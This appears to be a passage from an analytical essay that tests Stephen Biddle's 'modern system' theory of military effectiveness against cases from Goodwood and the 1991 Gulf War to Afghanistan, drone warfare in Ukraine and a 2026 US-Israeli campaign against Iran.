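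Some historians also argue that the British commander, General Montgomery, never intended Goodwood to achieve a breakthrough. Clash of Steel calls the result a stalemate that held five panzer divisions near Caen while the American army to the west broke out against one and a half. If that is right, Goodwood failed as an operation but helped the campaign. This doesn't weaken Biddle's argument much, because his theory is about operations.

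On the count above, Britain lost about 29% of its tanks and Germany between 43% and 46%. Germany held its ground, but it lost a larger share of its tanks and could replace them less easily than Britain could.

### Tanks and the choice of cases

Cohen's second historical objection is that tanks had transformed war by 1940. *Breakthroughs* (1994), published by the MIT Defense and Arms Control Studies Program and introduced by the political scientist Barry Posen, likewise treats armoured breakthrough as central to warfare since the tank became the core of modern armies at the start of the Second World War. Goodwood shows that a mass of tanks was not enough to get through a deep defence. Michael shows that an army could get through a shallow one almost without tanks, but its soldiers then had to advance on foot, with guns and supplies following slowly over broken ground, and they never turned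 the breakthrough into a decisive victory. In May 1940, by contrast, German armoured divisions went from the river Meuse to the Channel coast in about a week. So Biddle is right that armies with tanks still needed the modern system, and Cohen is right that tanks made a breakthrough much more valuable.

Cohen also thinks that Biddle's choice of cases favours his theory. According to the Ashbrook Center's account of his design, Biddle's defence is that he chose battles that seemed to favour rival theories. This is a sound way to refute a strong claim, since one well-documented failure, such as Goodwood, disproves the idea that a large advantage in tanks and aircraft is enough for a breakthrough.

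Studying only battles in which the weaker-looking side did well is a poor way to measure how much each factor usually matters. Such battles are unusual, and a researcher who collects them will find that numbers seldom matter. An ordinary battle, in which the larger and better-equipped army wins, would fit both theories and so would be left out.

Comparing Michael and Goodwood also can't separate the effect of the modern system from a general German superiority in fighting. The German army, which many historians rate above its opponents, was the more skilful side in both battles. Its advantage might have come from officer selection, training and cohesion as well as the specific methods in Biddle's list. In a stronger pair, the German army itself would fail when it defended without depth or attacked without cover, against opponents who did better.

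### The statistical tests

Statistics could answer the charge that Biddle chose his cases selectively, because the researcher takes every case in a data set. Biddle used three data sets: the Correlates of War project, which records wars between states and the resources of those states; CDB90, a collection of land battles; and MILTECH, which covers the technology of states' weapons. He tested hypotheses about casualties, territory gained and duration.

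Measures of preponderance (population, economic output, military spending and number of military personnel) predicted the winners of wars little better than chance, according to *Military Power*, and measures of technological sophistication also did poorly. The data flatly contradicted most of the hypotheses Biddle drew from the older theories and supported, or mostly supported, most of those he drew from his own.

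However, none of the three data sets records force employment, such as how deep a defence was or whether infantry moved under cover, so Biddle had to test his theory indirectly.

One approach used an army's nationality as a stand-in for its skill. This is crude, since an army's skill changes over time and nationality also reflects wealth, geography, allies and equipment. A more ingenious approach measured how much battle outcomes varied. If better weapons harm exposed armies much more than covered ones, outcomes should vary more as weapons improve, and this can be tested without knowing which armies took cover.

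The two companies described earlier illustrate the idea. With the older gun, one company lost 50 men and the other 10, an average of 30 with each company 20 away from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 20² = 400. With a gun twice as fast the losses are 100 and 20, the mean is 60 and the variance is 40² = 1,600. A Goldfeld-Quandt test compares two such variances, in this case from an earlier and a later group of battles, through the ratio

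F = (later variance) / (earlier variance),

which here equals 4. A ratio well above 1, in a large enough sample, suggests that results really have become more scattered. For duration Biddle could use hazard analysis, which estimates how likely an operation or war is to end at each moment, given that it hasn't ended yet.

Biddle's theory predicts a growing spread of results, but other theories could too. Results would also vary more if the gap between the best and worst weapons grew, or if rich states fought poor ones more often. Even in the illustration, the variance rises simply because both companies' losses have doubled. So the tests are stronger evidence against the simple theories of numbers and technology than for the modern system in particular.

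*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and finds relative military capability the most powerful and consistent. This seriously challenges the claim that resources predict little better than chance. It bears less directly on Biddle's own theory, because the outcome of a war can depend on alliances, determination and strategy as well as on battlefield performance. How sharply the two findings conflict also depends on what the measure of capability includes. A measure based partly on spending, for example, would capture some training along with the equipment.

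The same article's finding on whether democracies win more wars depends on whether the researcher counts a single country, Israel, as a Western or a non-Western democracy. Biddle's use of nationality as a stand-in for skill is vulnerable to the same problem, particularly if a few armies that fought many battles dominate the sample.

### Does "modern" mean "the side that won"?

Cohen's most damaging charge is that "modern" may end up meaning only "victorious." If an analyst infers from an army's victory that it must have used cover and combined arms well, and then explains the victory by the modern system, the explanation is circular and no battle could count against it.

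Whether the charge holds depends on whether someone can judge an army's force employment before knowing the outcome. Several of Biddle's variables can clearly be judged in advance. Anyone with the German maps could have measured the depth of the defences south of Caen on 17 July 1944. British intelligence tried to measure it and got it wrong, but only because its information was faulty. A staff officer can also count the troops held in reserve, measure the width of the sector under attack, and work out from the orders how fast the attacker plans to move. The British decision to defend in shallow positions in 1918 was also visible before the attack began.

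It is harder to judge in advance how well soldiers will use the ground, how closely infantry will follow tanks, and whether junior officers will act without orders. An analyst can look at training and past performance, but most of the direct evidence comes from the battle itself, and someone who knows that an army collapsed will easily find signs of carelessness. The study of Russia's 2008 war with Georgia showed that a small change in the fraction of troops exposed can reverse the formal model's prediction, so the answer can depend on the quantity an analyst can least reliably estimate beforehand.

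The Georgian study is also the best reason to reject the strong form of the charge, because the model's prediction was wrong. A theory that meant only "the winner was modern" could not have made a wrong prediction. The study also openly acknowledges the failure by looking outside the model for an explanation, instead of relabelling the Georgians after the fact.

Cohen's charge is therefore wrong about the theory as Biddle defined it, but partly right about how he tested it. He chose and coded his historical cases knowing who had won, and his statistics relied on stand-ins for how armies fought. Grauer and Horowitz (2012) set out to test the modern system itself in *What Determines Military Victory?* (*Security Studies*). Any such test has to replace national labels with a judgement about how each army fought. In the most convincing version, researchers would code depth, reserves, training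 and plans from documents written before the battle, without knowing the result, and then compare their codes with what happened. If several researchers working separately agreed, that would show that the categories don't depend on one person's reading of history.

Even a perfect test of that kind would test only land battle. Cohen complains that Biddle leaves out war in the air and at sea, and gives Kosovo as his example. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, without a ground invasion, until its government agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, a province where they were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels. Biddle had excluded bombing aimed at forcing a government to surrender, so Kosovo doesn't refute him, but it does limit what anyone can infer from Michael and Goodwood. Troops who hide well may survive an air campaign and still have to go home because their government has given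 in, and a theory of how armies take and hold ground explains little about when governments give in.

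## Did precision weapons win in Iraq in 1991 and Afghanistan in 2001?

People credit new technology with victory in the Gulf War of 1991 and the American campaign in Afghanistan in 2001 more readily than in almost any other war. In both, American forces could find targets and hit them accurately from far away, and they won quickly and lost few people. Biddle thought many analysts had misread the Gulf War. After 1991, they concluded that a revolution in military affairs had begun, meaning a rapid change in warfare that makes older forces and methods largely ineffective. They expected long-range guided weapons and a contest over information to replace the armoured breakthrough.

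### The price of victory in 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991 and attacked on the ground on 24 February. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), the coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times higher, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times higher.

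Analysts had expected the coalition to win but greatly overestimated its losses. Biddle therefore set out to explain the low loss rate rather than the victory.

Bombing before the ground attack destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre, and the conscript infantry at the border mostly gave up. But some 2,000 tanks survived, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than 24% of its tanks and fought back. Many people thought the bombing had destroyed the Iraqi army or broken its will, but Biddle counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in units known to have resisted. Iraqi forces destroyed about 40 coalition armoured vehicles, or one for every 30 of the Iraqi ones in those units. In 1967, Arab armies had destroyed one Israeli tank for every seven or eight of their own.

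Others credited the American M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights detect heat through darkness and dust. But the US Marines fought mostly in older M60A1 tanks without those sights, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army. In exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly trained opposing force that simulated Soviet-designed T-72s, the Guard's best tank.

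Iraqi incompetence does not seem enough to explain the coalition's low loss rate. Israel in 1967 and Britain against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 also faced much less skilled enemies, and their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's.

Biddle argued that the skill gap and the new technology multiplied each other's effects. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Guard left its tanks on the surface behind heaps of loose sand. In the flat desert, American crews could see the heaps and aim at them from thousands of metres away, and they saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn the main position of the attack, although a one-word radio message would have been enough.

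Air power made that second mistake worse. During weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, which were the aircraft's main targets, and to run for shelters when they heard explosions. When American tanks opened fire without warning, many crews took it for another air raid. In one sector, about 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis fire back.

### Simulating the battle of 73 Easting

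Biddle tested this idea on the battle of 73 Easting. On the afternoon of 26 February, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each about the size of a company, ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They destroyed most of it in about an hour, then beat off counterattacks. In all, the brigade lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley, a lightly armoured fighting vehicle, and killed one of its crew. The storm kept aircraft from supporting the attack, so guided bombs played no direct part in the battle.

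Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon afterwards and interviewed the American soldiers. They used the results to re-create the battle on linked vehicle simulators, showed the re-creation to the participants and corrected what they said was wrong. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, then moved these data into Janus, the combat simulation that Biddle and his colleagues had used in their 1991 study of thin defences. Janus tracks each vehicle separately and leaves the result of each shot partly to chance.

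Their version set 65 American tanks and Bradleys against 91 Iraqi armoured vehicles. They placed the Iraqi vehicles within about five metres of their recorded positions and moved the American ones along their recorded routes. To imitate the storm, they limited ordinary sights to 400 metres and gave thermal sights a range of 1,500 metres or more. They also had to make some guesses, such as assuming that every Iraqi vehicle had a crew, and they left out the Iraqi counterattacks.

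Averaged over three runs, the simulated losses came close to those of the real battle. But the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, compared with 125 in reality, which Christenson and Zirkle attribute largely to crude ammunition data and different rules about targets. A simulation can produce accurate losses even when it gets parts of the fighting wrong, which is a reason to trust large differences between its runs more than exact figures.

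Christenson and Zirkle found that sensors mattered most. Turning all the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack made little difference by itself. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for each Iraqi vehicle they destroyed. With both changes, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 attacking vehicles.

Biddle used the same battle to vary skill as well as technology. He corrected the Iraqis' two errors, took away American thermal sights, and took away the air supremacy that had driven Iraqi crews out of their vehicles. In one run he spread the American formation over about 30 kilometres, as a poorly trained unit might have done on a long approach march. Biddle reports these results:

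| Run | Thermal sights | Air supremacy | Iraqis dug in | Iraqis warned | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Only digging in corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 |
| No thermal sights | No | Yes | No | No | 16 |
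| No thermal sights, warning corrected | No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | No | No | No | No | 40 |
| American formation strung out | Yes | Yes | No | No | More than 25 |

When Biddle corrected both errors, Iraqi losses also fell, from 86 vehicles to about 30. A properly dug-in tank sits entirely below ground while its commander looks out of the hatch, and it drives up a short ramp to fire only when he sees a target. The Americans could see much further through the storm with thermal sights than the Iraqis could, but the Iraqi tanks stayed hidden until the Americans came close. Since the Iraqi crews had been warned, they were also in their tanks and ready to fire.

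### What an interaction effect is

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as with the two Iraqi errors. With American technology at full strength, better digging alone raised American losses from 2 to 5, and warning alone left them at about 2. Correcting both errors raised losses to almost 50, compared with about 5 if the effects had simply added up.

To put this in symbols, let Y be American losses, and let the two subscripts show whether the Iraqis dug in and whether they had warning, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The interaction is

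Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = 50 − 5 − 2 + 2 = 45.

About 45 of the 48 extra losses come from the combination. Either error alone was enough to ruin the defence, so an army that fixed only one would have seen almost no benefit and might have concluded that training was a waste of money.

The same figures show why Biddle thinks that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. With their full technology, the American attackers lost 48 more vehicles when the Iraqis made neither error than when they made both. Without thermal sights or air supremacy, the attackers lost 40 vehicles even when the Iraqis made both errors. Biddle counts 68 American vehicles in the attack, so they could have lost at most 28 more if the Iraqis had made neither. Good defensive skill therefore made more difference against the better-equipped attacker.

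In the runs, better technology didn't always help more against a worse enemy. Thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis made both errors, but 37 when the Iraqis had warning and were still badly dug in. The sights mattered less in the first case because the Americans could also exploit the Iraqis' surprise.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Janus gives every soldier American-quality skills unless the analyst introduces errors, so the Iraqis in the "error-free" run were roughly American-quality troops with Iraqi equipment. Biddle acknowledges that the real Guard would have needed much wider reforms to perform this well. In the US Army's own simulation, better Iraqi positions made much less difference than in Biddle's runs. Biddle argues that the Army modelled shallower positions that left the turrets exposed, so its results looked like his runs with only one error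 corrected. This is plausible, but it means the most important result depends on one detail of how a tank is dug in.

### The dispute over the Gulf War

*International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critical responses and his reply in 1997. He replied at greater length in a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body.

According to Biddle's (1997) *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Daryl Press argued that either better skill or better technology would have been enough on its own to produce the 1991 victory. Press cited the Burqan oil field as evidence for skill, because lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi al Batin, where he thought Iraqi gunners hit American tanks at close range but could not get through their armour.

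Biddle replied that the Marines had an easier task at Burqan because they were mostly defending, while most American units had to attack prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits at point-blank range. The Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s, whose armour is much thinner at the sides and rear than at the front. A more skilled defender would have tried for more of those side shots.

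Biddle's argument about these two battles is more convincing than Press's. Biddle also replied that Press had changed the question, explaining the one-sided victory instead of the very low loss rate. That is a fair defence of Biddle's article, but the single-weapon claim is about who wins, and Press may well be right that the coalition had more advantages than it needed to win.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle relied on a simulation of one short battle and neglected air power. They thought the coalition's better awareness of the battlefield explained more. Biddle replied that the simulation took up about 8 of his article's 40 pages, and that his theory counted air power as part of advanced technology. He also noted that the Iraqis had fought about as badly in their war with Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air, so bombing could not have caused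 their incompetence. Thomas Keaney, the third critic, thought air technology mattered most.

In one of his replies, Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if their skills had stayed the same. This conflicts with Christenson and Zirkle's simulation, in which the Iraqis won the exchange as soon as they had thermal sights, even with badly positioned vehicles. The likely reason is that Janus simulated them with American gunnery and crews already in place. Neither the simulation nor the war can show how the real Guard would have used better sights.

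Cohen returned to the Gulf War in his 2005 criticism of *Military Power*. He objected to measuring technology by the age of weapons, as Biddle's model does, and complained that Biddle gave too little weight to five weeks of bombing.

The first objection is strong, because an army can fit new sights and ammunition to an old tank without changing the tank's date of introduction. An average of dates is also a poor guide to how well weapons, sensors and aircraft work together. On this measure, Georgia had better technology than Russia in 2008. Because the measure is so crude, technology's poor showing in Biddle's statistics is weaker evidence than it seems.

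The complaint about bombing is only partly right. Biddle did explain how air attack helped the ground troops, and he removed that help in one of his simulation runs, but he tested only its effect on whether crews were in their vehicles. Bombing also damaged headquarters and communications, hindered Iraqi movement, and killed or demoralised many soldiers in the forward divisions. The collapse of those divisions let the coalition reach the Guard quickly. Biddle suspects that the conscripts in them may never have wanted to fight, but a simulation of one battle against the Guard can't test that.

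The new weapons of 1991 were not enough to guarantee victory, because attackers who had all of them did badly against a skilled defender both in the simulation and at the National Training Center. They were probably not necessary either. Most forecasters expected the coalition to win, though with heavier losses, and the Marines broke through Iraqi defences in old tanks, although under the protection of modern aircraft. The weapons did greatly reduce deaths on the winning side, but only because the Iraqis made mistakes that left them vulnerable to these weapons.

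### The Afghan model

Afghanistan is a better case for precision weapons because the side that won had been doing badly before the United States intervened. By 2001 the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias, had been fighting the Taliban government for years and held only 10 to 15% of the country. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States set out to remove the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden and al Qaeda. It began bombing on 7 October and sent small teams of special forces to join Afghan commanders. The northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif fell on 10 November and Kabul, the capital, on 13 November. The Taliban leadership fled Kandahar, its southern stronghold, on the night of 6 December.

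This combination of special forces, precision bombs and local allies became known as the Afghan model. The commandos found targets and directed aircraft to them. Enthusiasts thought the bombs killed most of the enemy, so the allies had only to protect the commandos, deal with a few survivors and occupy the ground. If so, the United States could overthrow other governments with the help of almost any local militia. Sceptics replied that the Taliban were unusually weak and unpopular and that Afghan fighters changed sides easily.

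In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Biddle (2002) rejected both views. He drew on official documents, 46 interviews with participants ranging from special forces sergeants to a major general, and an inspection of the Shah-i-Kot valley, the site of a large battle in March 2002. Because he interviewed only Americans, the evidence is better on what they saw than on why their enemies fought or fled.

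He found that most defections came after the fighting had turned. The key battle in the north was on 5 November at the hamlet of Bai Beche, where Afghan cavalry overran Soviet-built positions that the Taliban had reinforced with all their available reserves. American teams had reported few if any defections before then. The largest surrenders came later, at Mazar-e-Sharif and Konduz.

Not all the defenders were poor soldiers. The Afghan Taliban often had little training, but the foreign fighters, many of them from al Qaeda, were better trained and more committed. They made up perhaps 8,000 to 12,000 of the Taliban's 40,000 to 50,000 troops and did much of the fighting in the most important battles.

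The defenders also quickly adopted methods of the modern system. At first the Afghan Taliban stood on ridges where American teams could easily see them. By 22 October, they had smeared their vehicles with mud as camouflage. At Bai Beche the defenders had overhead cover, and by March al Qaeda fighters were digging dummy positions to draw American fire.

Bombing alone could not defeat al Qaeda's fighters in Afghanistan. They survived air attack at Bai Beche, along Highway 4 south of Kandahar and in the Shah-i-Kot valley, and ground troops had to overrun them. On Highway 4 and at Sayed Slim Kalay, a village north of Kandahar, al Qaeda counterattackers got to point-blank range unseen. At Tora Bora in December, Afghan allies failed to press the attack, and many al Qaeda fighters escaped, possibly including bin Laden. Biddle concluded that this way of fighting needs ground forces at least as well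 trained and equipped as their opponents.

Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith made the opposing case in *Winning with Allies*, published in *International Security* in the winter of 2005–06. They argued that the model did not depend on unusual Afghan conditions, and pointed to its use in northern Iraq in 2003, where American special forces and aircraft supported Kurdish fighters. In their view, enemy troops who gather to stop a ground attack become easy targets for air strikes, but if they scatter, they are too thinly spread to stop even a modest ground force. Allies could therefore win without matching the enemy's skill.

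Both sides accept that someone has to attack on the ground. Without that threat, the defenders could stay scattered and hidden. The two sides disagree about how good the ground force has to be, and the evidence is mixed. The Northern Alliance did not become a better army in October 2001. According to Biddle, the American teams had no time to train it, and the first significant delivery of weapons to the Afghan commander at Bai Beche, only light weapons and ammunition, arrived at 2 a.m. on the day of the battle. Much the same militias that had been losing for years were winning within weeks, which suggests that American air power can make up for a lot of weakness on the ground.

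Tora Bora is weak evidence for Biddle because the Afghans there had different aims from the Americans and may have lacked the will to attack more than the skill. His strongest evidence is that hidden defenders repeatedly survived heavy bombing and ground troops had to defeat them at close quarters. This shows that close combat was necessary, but not that America's allies had to be as skilled as their enemies. Biddle also judged each force's skill after he knew how the battles had ended.

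Precision weapons were therefore not sufficient in Afghanistan either, even if we count only the fall of the Taliban government and not the later failure to build a lasting replacement. But they were much closer to being necessary than they had been in the Gulf. The Northern Alliance almost certainly would not have won that autumn without American air power, and older unguided bombs would have been far less useful against small, scattered targets close to friendly troops. The United States could probably have overthrown the Taliban with a large army of its own, but more slowly and at greater expense. For the militias that did most of the fighting on the ground, the bombs and the teams directing them were probably necessary to win.

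## Have drones overturned the theory in Ukraine and Iran?

Aerial drones are the strongest candidate so far for the kind of technology that Biddle accepted would overturn the modern system. In Ukraine they watch the ground day and night, and a soldier can steer one onto a target many kilometres away. The war there, which began with Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, also falls within the limits Biddle set for his theory.

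### Biddle's argument in 2023

In August 2023 Biddle argued in Military Times that some of the tools in Ukraine were new but most of the results were not. His first example was tank losses, which had been heavier in the world wars, when few people thought the tank was obsolete. In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they entered the war with, and many observers concluded that the tank was becoming obsolete. Germany lost 113% of its initial stock in 1943 and 122% in 1944, which was possible because its factories kept replacing the losses. The Soviet Union lost 109% and 80% in the same years. At Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days.

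Biddle made a similar argument about artillery. If artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties and the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's estimate of those casualties was right, every hundred Ukrainian shells had killed or wounded about eight Russians. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle saw a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred shells each year, and he attributed the lack of a sudden jump to adaptation. For example, the Russians jammed the satellite signals that guided American HIMARS rockets, and troops on both sides spread out, took cover and hid.

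The tank figures are good evidence that heavy losses don't prove a weapon obsolete. They are weaker evidence that tanks still do their old job, because an army that keeps its tanks away from the enemy also loses few of them. The artillery figures fit his argument less well than he suggests. A straight line through the figures for the two world wars would reach about six casualties per hundred shells by 2022, so eight is a third above the trend. More importantly, both comparisons describe a period when artillery did most of the killing, which it no longer does.

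### The front in 2025 and 2026

The front line is more than 1,100 kilometres long and has moved little since late 2022. Soldiers call the belt along it the kill zone, where drones quickly find and attack almost anything that moves. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put its depth at 10 to 20 kilometres in August 2025. By June 2026, one Ukrainian official put it at 20 to 40 kilometres and another at 50 in places, according to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi*. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gave 16 to 32 kilometres on each side of the line in October. These estimates are rough, and the depth varies by sector.

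Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the war from Ukraine, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front (about six per kilometre). They sit in groups of two to four, hundreds of metres apart and mostly underground. Their main job is to spot Russian soldiers and report them to drone crews further back, who hunt them from the air.

In a spring 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, Lee said that infantry in some brigades spend at least three months in these positions without relief, and many spend six or nine. Large drones drop almost all their food, water and ammunition. Vehicles often can't reach the positions, so a wounded soldier has to walk out or wait for a ground robot. One soldier walked 18 kilometres to leave his position. These journeys can take days because soldiers prefer to move in bad weather, when the threat from drones is lower. A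 Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group took four hours to cover a kilometre.

Large breakthroughs have disappeared. Večernji list's *Smrtonosna zona duga oko 20 km gdje se vode najžešće bitke*, published in November 2025, reports the view of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that neither side can gather enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front to achieve one. Russia instead attacks with groups of two to eight soldiers, according to the article, and needs two or three days to assemble each group. The soldiers creep through woods and ruins and try to collect behind Ukrainian positions. In early November, helped by fog and rain, they got through the defences at the eastern city of Pokrovsk after a year of failed attempts. Lee says Russian advances slow every winter, when the trees are bare and thermal cameras pick out warm bodies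 more easily.

### Production and casualties

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. In 2023 the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and Zelenskyy then sought to produce a million in 2024 (*Ghost in the Machine*, 2025). Molloy's figure for 2025 is 4.5 million FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching their video through goggles. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) gives a reported 4 million drones of all kinds.

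Figures for 2026 vary more. Boot writes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones, while NPR quotes Zelenskyy's claim of 10 million and an expected Russian output of more than 7 million. Molloy also mentions 20 million for Ukraine, but that is how many its manufacturers could make with enough foreign money.

There is also reason to doubt the production figures. Molloy says Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million over the year, little more than half the output she reports. Stockpiling, faulty drones, and exaggeration by manufacturers and officials could each explain some of the gap.

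Estimates of the losses drones inflict on Russian forces come mainly from the Ukrainian side. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes that drone units make up 20% of the force and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Molloy also attributes about 80% of casualties to drones, along with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Burke's *August in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian defence source who put the share of casualties at 97.8%. That may be too high, because drones often film their own strikes and artillery hits may go unseen. But even after correcting for a large overcount, drones would still account for far more casualties than artillery.

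A weapon's share of casualties is a poor measure of whether it is winning the war. Artillery caused most of the casualties in Ukraine in 2023, but it didn't win the war for either side.

### Dispersion taken further

One reading of this evidence is that the modern system's logic still holds and armies have taken it further. Exposed troops still get killed, and troops still survive by hiding, spreading out and moving in small groups with little direct control. The Russians who slipped through at Pokrovsk used much the same idea as the German stormtroops who passed British strongpoints in the mist in March 1918. A line of six soldiers per kilometre also supports Biddle's conclusion about thin defences from his 1991 simulations, although the figure leaves out the drone crews and gunners behind the line.

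Drones also fall short of Biddle's own standard. Some infantry have survived in the same hole for six months, which would be impossible if drones could reliably find and destroy any target. Russia now uses guided bombs and drones to flatten buildings and woods near the front, which would make little sense if cover no longer protected troops.

Tanks have adapted as well. The Hoover Institution describes vehicles with steel mesh screens, explosive armour that blunts incoming warheads, and jammers. Some experts told Burke that a modern tank can survive 10 to 20 hits from FPV drones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, claimed in 2024 that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank. Even if it takes 20 drones, they cost only $100,000. A better argument for the tank comes from senior Ukrainian officers, who told Burke that drones still support ground troops and armoured vehicles, which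 remain the backbone of the force.

On this reading, drones also work only as part of an integrated system. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst, argued on ChinaTalk in autumn 2026 that buying drones achieves nothing without drone platoons and companies. Ukraine has formed drone companies within its brigades and created a separate service for unmanned systems. It has also built Delta, software that combines reports from drones, sensors and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that integrating software and managing information matter more to combat effectiveness than any one weapon's performance. In its account, AI has mainly sped up analysis and navigation, while people have kept control of lethal decisions.

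That autumn, Ukraine could do much less with the same drones because one part of the system supporting them stopped working properly. Ukraine steers many of its longer-range drones through Starshield, a satellite service that SpaceX runs under government contracts. Someone in the United States limited the speed at which drones could use it to about 160 kilometres an hour, and Ukrainian units received no explanation. According to Kofman, many drones then flew slowly enough for Russian interceptors to shoot them down, and some heavy ones couldn't fly that slowly. The limit also hampered the jet-powered interceptors that Ukraine was developing to stop fast Russian drones. Kofman estimates that 99% of the systems in Ukraine are semi-autonomous at best, so nearly all rely on a connection to a human operator.

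### A revolution in military affairs

Zagorodnyuk agrees that technology alone doesn't make a revolution. He thinks it must also make established doctrines unreliable, and that this is happening now, mainly because precise weapons have become cheap. The guided weapons of the 1990s were accurate but expensive, so Western armies bought few of them and relied on accuracy instead of volume. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, call the new approach "precise mass", meaning the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons.

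Precise mass undermines two assumptions of Western doctrine. The first is that control of the air protects the troops below. An air force can now defeat every enemy jet and still face thousands of drones flying a hundred metres above the ground. The second is that an attacker can gather a large force near the point where it wants to break through. Zagorodnyuk writes that drones now usually inflict losses on massed troops before those troops meet enemy ground units.

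The best evidence that this matters to skilled armies comes from a training exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Burke cites, a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out an American armoured brigade. US brigades train in combined arms, so Biddle's theory would predict that this one copes much better than a poorly trained force. An exercise can't reproduce a war, and the Americans might do better with more anti-drone equipment. Still, the result suggests the skills that protected good armies in 1991 are no longer enough.

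Zagorodnyuk and Biddle disagree mostly about whether skilled attackers can still concentrate their forces. Biddle expected no generation of technology to favour defenders in general, but Zagorodnyuk thinks drones do, at least for now.

Biddle's own model, in which attackers race against the defender's reserves, helps explain why that might be. A drone crew several kilometres behind the front can strike anywhere within range soon after someone spots an attack, without having to move. This gives the defender a kind of reserve that arrives very quickly and risks few lives. Meanwhile, the attackers have become much slower. At four hours per kilometre, a group would need 80 hours to cross a belt 20 kilometres deep, and would arrive on foot with little heavy equipment.

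But drones can't have started the stalemate, because the front settled in late 2022, when Ukraine was making only a few thousand drones a year. Mines, artillery, trenches and the weaknesses of both armies must have been the main causes. Drones may have kept the front from moving since, and they very probably allow Ukraine to hold it with so few infantry.

The evidence from Ukraine therefore supports a modified version of Biddle's theory. He was right that exposure determines how much damage a weapon does, and that troops can reduce their exposure by changing their behaviour. But defenders can now concentrate their fire without concentrating their troops, and attackers struggle to concentrate either people or vehicles. It isn't clear whether this change will last. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, calls it a tactical revolution but doubts that drones will dominate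 for long, because countermeasures are developing quickly.

A decisive test would need a well-trained army with plenty of infantry, its own drone units and good defences against enemy drones. Such an army should be able to mass and break through again if Biddle is right, but should still find this extremely difficult if Zagorodnyuk is right. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has been able to run this test. Lee describes the Russian infiltrators as poorly trained, and Ukraine is short of infantry.

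### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the main fighting stopped 39 days later, on 8 April. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones against countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven members of the US armed forces. Six of them died in a single drone attack, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

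The American campaign was a severe test of expensive precision weapons. Boot reports that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Army's entire stock of its new PrSM missile. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials, and seem to have reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The US military said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in less than 100 hours, or roughly 480 a day (Israel National News, *CENTCOM commander*). If Scharre's total is right, the average for the rest of the war was about 70 a day. Iran may have been saving drones or running short of them, but bombing probably caused part of the drop.

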